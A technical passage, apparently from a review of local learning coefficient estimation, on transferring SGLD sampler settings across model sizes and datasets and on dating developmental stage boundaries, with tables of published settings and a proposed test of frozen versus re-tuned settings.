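The two findings are compatible, since a metric can create a jump in one task while another task has a real threshold. Neither shows whether a particular stage boundary is real. To check, a researcher can score the same answers both ways and run the detector on each curve. A boundary that appears only in the all-or-nothing score probably comes from the scoring. If both curves have a boundary but at different steps, the continuous score is usually the better guide to when the change began, and the all-or-nothing score shows when the model became reliable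 enough to give complete answers.

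## Carrying settings to larger architectures and other data

Researchers can inspect a probe set before they use it on a new model, but they can't tell from a step size of 0.001 alone whether it suits the model. Published LLC settings also vary widely, with γ alone ranging from 0.01 to 300 in the studies below. This variation comes partly from real differences between models and partly from different ways of writing the same sampler.

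### Published settings in common units

*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* uses a step η and injects noise with variance 2η, so ε is twice its η. It describes localization by a width h, so γ = 1/h². *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* also uses a width, because γ has another meaning in reinforcement learning. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* defines γ as Hoogland and colleagues do, but its printed update applies half the pull that its stated distribution implies. The table follows the stated distribution.

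| Model and data | Sampler | nβ | γ | ε | Chains × steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer language model, ordinary text | SGLD | 22 | 300 | 0.003 | 20 × 200 |
| Two-layer language model (3.3 million parameters), ordinary text | SGLD | 22 | 100 or 200 | 0.001 | 20 × 200 |
| Regression transformer (2.65 million parameters) | SGLD | 30 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 8 × 4,000 |
| Convolutional network moving through a grid | RMSProp SGLD | 1,000 | 200 | 0.000001 | 5 × 6,000 |
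| Small classifier of handwritten digits | SGLD | 10,000 | depends on the weights | 0.00001 | 5 × 100,000 |

In the example where curvature grows 1% per training step, the discrepancy mentioned earlier in the two-layer language model's γ would move a midpoint by 69 steps. The grid network's step size isn't comparable with the others because RMSProp rescales it for each parameter.

Dividing by nβ converts the two cutoffs from earlier sections into curvatures, γ/nβ for localization and 1/(εk·nβ) for a chain of k steps. The higher cutoff matters more. The chain diverges in directions with curvature above (4/ε − γ)/nβ. The last column of the table below shows how far a parameter with no effect on the loss typically ends up from the checkpoint.

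| Model | Cutoff from localization | Cutoff from chain length | Diverges above | Drift of an irrelevant parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer language model | 14 | 0.08 | 48 | 0.06 |
| Two-layer language model | 4.6 or 9.2 | 0.23 | about 180 | 0.10 or 0.07 |
| Regression transformer | 0.0003 | 0.17 | 2,700 | 0.45 |
| Digit classifier | depends on the weights | 0.0001 | about 40 | size of a typical weight |

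Localization sets the cutoff for the language models, and chain length sets it for the regression transformer. Multiplying the regression transformer's γ by ten would therefore change almost nothing, but doubling its chain length would halve the cutoff. The factor of one half missing from its printed update is harmless for the same reason. The grid network has a localization cutoff of 0.2, compared with a cutoff of 30 under Chen and Murfet's settings for the much larger Pythia-6.9B.

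These curvatures also depend on how each study measures loss. The regression transformer's loss is the squared error, and its data have a noise variance of 0.125, so the log loss is four times the squared error, apart from a constant. An nβ of 30 for squared error is therefore equivalent to 7.5 for log loss. If the noise variance were halved, it would be equivalent to 3.75. Moving to other data can thus change the statistical meaning of nβ even when the sampler's code and settings stay the same.

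### Calibration on a few checkpoints

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* looked for a plateau in ε when choosing its settings. A larger ε lowers the chain-length cutoff and increases the step-size error, so a plateau suggests that few directions lie near the cutoff and that none are close to diverging.

The calibration sweep used chains of 1,500 steps, but the final estimates used 4,000. The longer chains lowered the chain-length cutoff from 0.44 to 0.17, so the final detector was more sensitive to flat directions than the calibrated one.

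They then measured how much the loss drifted within the retained part of each chain by comparing the first 10% with the last 50%. The drift was below 1% of the mean at 16 of 25 checkpoints and below 2% at 22. The Geweke diagnostic, a stricter test, suggested that most chains had not converged, but the researchers disregarded it because the trends were so small.

The estimate's error can be larger than its measured drift. With this step size, directions with a combined pull a of 1 average only about 15% of their final variance over the retained steps. If these directions contributed 3% of the current estimate, the measured drift would be about 1%, but much longer chains would raise the estimate by about 17%.

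The clearest exceptions were the final checkpoints of runs with little variety in their training data, where the loss was still rising along the chain. The LLC fell late in training in all runs, and unfinished chains could exaggerate the fall in these runs. The researchers call their settings a compromise and kept them the same throughout to compare runs fairly.

### A larger transformer and different training tasks

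This regression transformer has about 50 times as many parameters as the one Hoogland and colleagues studied. When every training problem uses a new linear function, the two models' LLC curves have a similar shape, with an early plateau, a rise and a later fall. The researchers suggest that the larger model also starts by learning a very simple prediction, and that the late fall in its LLC may reflect the same collapse of internal weights that Hoogland and colleagues observed.

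This similarity doesn't test whether the same settings work for both models. The larger model trained for 150,000 steps instead of 500,000 and saw up to 16 examples per problem instead of eight. Its nβ was 30, compared with 148 for the smaller model. The researchers also didn't use a rule to date the stage boundaries in the new curves. The comparison supports the order of the stages but doesn't measure how far the boundaries moved.

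The study also varied the training data while keeping the architecture fixed. Each problem used one of M fixed linear functions. The model memorized the functions when M was small, but when M was large it learned ridge regression, a general method that also works on new functions. For M from about 16 to 128, the model first approached ridge regression and then switched to the memorized functions.

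The minimum of the loss on new functions gives the time of this switch without the LLC, because the loss falls while the model is learning the general method and rises afterwards. The minimum came at step 2,570 for M = 16, 3,300 for M = 46, 9,200 for M = 64 and 14,700 for M = 128.

For some of the smaller values in this range, the LLC spiked at about the same time. For larger values, the spike was weaker or missing, although the model still switched. The researchers suspect that the late drop in the LLC hid the spike. If so, a boundary can disappear when the data changes because two developments overlap, and re-tuning the sampler might not bring it back.

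The independent dates also depend on the width of the Gaussian kernel that the researchers used to smooth the loss curves. Its standard deviation was 20, probably measured in checkpoints, which would equal about 500 training steps near step 3,000 and about 1,300 near step 14,700.

The study also trained three smaller transformers, with layers 128 or 256 units wide instead of 512. The LLC curves are mostly similar across the four architectures, with subtle differences. The study lists only one set of sampler settings. If it used them for all four architectures, this comparison partly tests whether fixed settings carry over. A full test would also re-tune the sampler for each architecture and measure how far the stage boundaries move.

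### The same agent measured on different data

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* followed a network that learned to guide a mouse to a piece of cheese on a grid. In some training episodes the cheese was always in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The network often went through three policies:

- The mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
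- It headed for the top-left corner and collected the cheese if it could do so on the way.
- It went directly to the cheese.

The researchers dated each policy by comparing the network's action probabilities with the policy's definition, so the dates don't depend on the LLC. In 25 training runs, the LLC estimate averaged 28 under the first policy, 126 under the second and 329 under the third. The researchers chose six checkpoints within each policy's period for these averages, so the averages show that the LLC distinguishes the policies, but not whether it would have found the transitions at the right time.

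The researchers also estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. The corner-seeking and cheese-seeking policies both have zero regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) on these episodes. Even so, the LLC curve often had a spike or an abrupt change in slope when the network switched between them. These estimates varied much more, both within and between runs. The researchers say better settings might reduce this variation, but they didn't pursue this.

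This result suggests that a boundary can remain visible on other data but take a different form. A rule that detects plateaus would place a boundary at the top of a spike. If the LLC instead rises from one level to another, the same rule would mark the flat parts before and after the rise. The boundary dates could then differ even if the LLC responds to the same event in both cases.

### From two toy losses to a digit classifier

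*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* used the same nβ (10,000) and ε (0.00001) for its digit classifiers as for the toy losses u² and u²v². The localization width could not sensibly be reused, because a distance of 1 means something different in a two-parameter toy than in a network with small weights. The paper instead set the network's width to a multiplier c times the typical size (root mean square) of the weights at each checkpoint.

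For u²v², the estimate stayed between 0.44 and 0.46 at localization widths from 1 to 50, a 2,500-fold range in γ, but it was 0.34 at a width of 0.2 and 1.73 at 0.05. The method repeats the loss measurement at each sample to estimate and subtract noise. Two measurements per sample gave an estimate of 1.83, while eight or more gave 0.37 to 0.52.

The variance-based estimate was much more sensitive to large steps than the mean-based estimate described earlier. Multiplying the chosen step size by ten raised the variance-based estimate from 0.43 to 3.07, with a spread of 4.9 between trials. A step size that passes a check based on mean loss may therefore be unusable for a detector based on variance.

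The digit networks showed a broadly similar pattern at four multipliers, but the values differed greatly. The table shows the noise-corrected variance statistic, averaged over five networks.

| Multiplier c | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 | Networks with a rise after epoch 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,170 | 65 | 70 | 5 of 5 |
| 1 | 1,385 | 180 | 228 | 5 of 5 |
| 2 | 1,485 | 463 | 564 | 5 of 5 |
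| 4 | 1,246 | 840 | 894 | 4 of 5 |

This is evidence for a dip, but it gives little information about when the dip occurs. The turning point between epochs 37 and 49 described earlier comes from c = 1, where the researchers measured every epoch. At the other multipliers they measured only the three epochs in the table, so the minimum could have been almost anywhere between epochs 1 and 100. Even at c = 1, the average curve's values at epochs 35, 42 and 49 differ by only 1.2, less than the typical difference between networks.

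It is also unclear what the dip represents. A checkpoint that isn't at a minimum lies on a slope, and movement along that slope adds to the variance of the loss. When the researchers subtracted a linear estimate of this effect at c = 1, the statistic rose after epoch 40 in only two of the five networks. They therefore treat the statistic as a diagnostic specific to one localization width, not as an LLC.

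The step size is also suitable only when curvature is low. With ε·nβ = 0.1 and weak localization, the sampler's variance is about 5% too large at a curvature of 2, the curvature of u². It is twice the correct value at a curvature of 20, and the chain diverges at about 40. The networks were trained with a learning rate of 0.01, at which ordinary gradient descent is stable up to a curvature of 200, so training alone would not have kept the curvature low enough for the sampler.

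The chains did not visibly diverge, and at every multiplier the parameters moved by roughly the localization width on average. This suggests that localization rather than the loss limited the movement of most parameters. But an average over so many parameters could easily hide large step-size errors in a few steep directions.

### Ways to rescale the settings

The main alternatives to freezing the raw values preserve different properties of the measurement.

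| Method | What it keeps fixed | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze ε, γ, nβ and chain length | Cutoffs in absolute curvature | The share of directions below the cutoffs |
| Rescale with curvature | Estimates for quadratic directions | Estimates for more degenerate directions |
| Rescale with weight size | Movement relative to the weights | The effect of that movement on the loss |
| Rescale with width | The size of the disturbance to each unit's output | Curvature differences from other causes |
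| Target a diagnostic | One measure of chain quality | The cutoffs, and errors the diagnostic misses |
| Re-tune | The criteria for accepting a setting | All the numerical settings |

Suppose every curvature in a new model is four times as high. If the sampler uses full gradients, multiplying γ by 4 and dividing ε by 4, with nβ and the chain length unchanged, gives the same estimate for every quadratic direction. If γ instead stays at 10, the midpoint in the example with 1% growth comes 139 steps earlier, at step 672 rather than step 811, even with perfect sampling.

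The same rule would localize quartic directions too strongly. Their estimate depends on γ divided by the square root of the product of nβ and the quartic coefficient, so if the coefficient quadruples, γ should only double. Steep and flat directions may also change by different amounts. The researcher should use one scaling factor for γ throughout the run, because recalculating it at every checkpoint could cancel out the growth in curvature that the detector is meant to find.

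Scaling with weight size addresses the problem Ji and colleagues found in Pythia-1B, where the sampler moved weights by several times their size. But the same relative movement can have very different effects in different networks. In the digit classifiers at c = 1, each weight moved by about the size of a typical weight, yet the loss at epoch 100 rose only from 0.016 to about 0.054.

The rule also lowers γ during training if the weights grow. In the grid experiments, the overall size of the weights ranged from 70 to 77 and increased throughout training. Growth from 70 to 77 would lower γ by 17%, which would move a midpoint about 19 steps earlier in the example with 1% growth.

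Lau and colleagues suggest μ-parametrization as a direction for future work. Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced this set of rules for scaling a network's initial weights and learning rates with its width, so that a learning rate tuned on a narrow network also works on a wide one. The rules would need to be adapted for a sampler because it also adds noise.

If the sampler moves each weight independently by about 1/√γ, the output of a unit that adds up n inputs of similar size changes in proportion to √(n/γ). Making the layer four times as wide doubles this change unless γ also grows fourfold. Training updates, by contrast, tend to move the weights in a coordinated way, so their effect can grow in proportion to n. In SGLD, the same step size controls both the gradient step and the noise, so a rule designed for learning rates may not suit both.

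Choosing settings to meet a diagnostic avoids having to predict how curvature scales, but the diagnostic may not transfer. In language models, a common check is whether the loss levels off along the chain. In the grid experiments, regret has an upper limit, so it can also level off when the sampler has moved to useless policies. The researchers therefore had to check that regret stayed well below that of a generic policy. They also checked that the sampler was not improving the policy and that the change in regret was larger than the noise.

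Re-tuning is the most direct way to adapt to the new model, but it can require a lot of compute. Estimating the LLC at one checkpoint of the grid network took about five GPU-hours, more than the three hours needed to train the network. If several settings pass, choosing one arbitrarily would also hide part of the uncertainty in the boundary.

### A test of frozen settings

The regression study varied the architecture, and the grid study varied the data used for the estimate. Neither compared frozen settings with re-tuned ones on the same checkpoints to measure boundary displacement. A direct test would take five steps:

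1. Tune the sampler and the boundary rule on a small model, then freeze all their settings.
2. Apply the frozen detector to several training runs of a larger model.
3. Re-tune on the larger model without looking at the boundaries, and keep every setting that passes the chain checks.
4. Match the boundaries, calculate the displacement in each run, and count missing and extra boundaries separately.
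5. Compare the frozen and re-tuned dates with a date that doesn't depend on the detector.

The frozen and re-tuned boundaries should be compared within each run, because differences between runs could otherwise hide a consistent error. For example, the re-tuned boundary might vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1,500 steps, while the frozen boundary falls 700 to 900 steps after the re-tuned one in each of five runs. This shift is smaller than the variation between runs, but it is clearly systematic. The choice among acceptable settings couldn't explain it if those settings gave dates spanning only 300 steps within a run. If the dates spanned 2,000 steps, however, the test couldn't show that freezing the settings had made the date worse.

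The regression transformers would be a practical place to start. A researcher could tune the settings on the version with 128-unit layers, freeze them and apply them to the version with 512-unit layers. For values of M where the LLC spikes, the loss on new functions would provide the independent date. Estimating the LLC throughout one run takes about one TPU-hour, so comparing the frozen settings with nine acceptable alternatives on five runs would take about 50 TPU-hours. Training the five larger models would take another 15 to 20.

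The researcher should change the architecture and the data in separate experiments. It would also help to freeze only the sampler in one comparison and only the boundary rule in another, since either could cause the displacement. As a control, the researcher could repeat the whole procedure on new runs of the small model. Any displacement there would come from the tuning process, because the architecture and data would be the same.

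The grid experiments could test a change of data. The researchers trained the network under 12 combinations of conditions, and in two of them it never adopted the corner-seeking policy. Where it did, the switch to that policy came at about gradient step

−180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − d)

where α is the share of episodes with the cheese in a random position and d is the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values later rewards. The error was at most about 9%. With α = 0.6, raising d from 0.97 to 0.98 moves the predicted transition from step 736 to step 988. A frozen detector should find a similar delay.

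The independent dates would limit the precision of this test. The researchers dated the start of a policy to when the network's distance from it fell to 15% of the maximum possible. Lowering this threshold to 8.5% lengthened the median interval between the first two policies by up to 43%, while thresholds from 12% to 16% changed it by no more than 10%. The test should therefore repeat the dating at several thresholds. If the frozen and re-tuned boundaries differ by less than the dates vary across thresholds, the test can measure the displacement but can't determine which boundary is more accurate.
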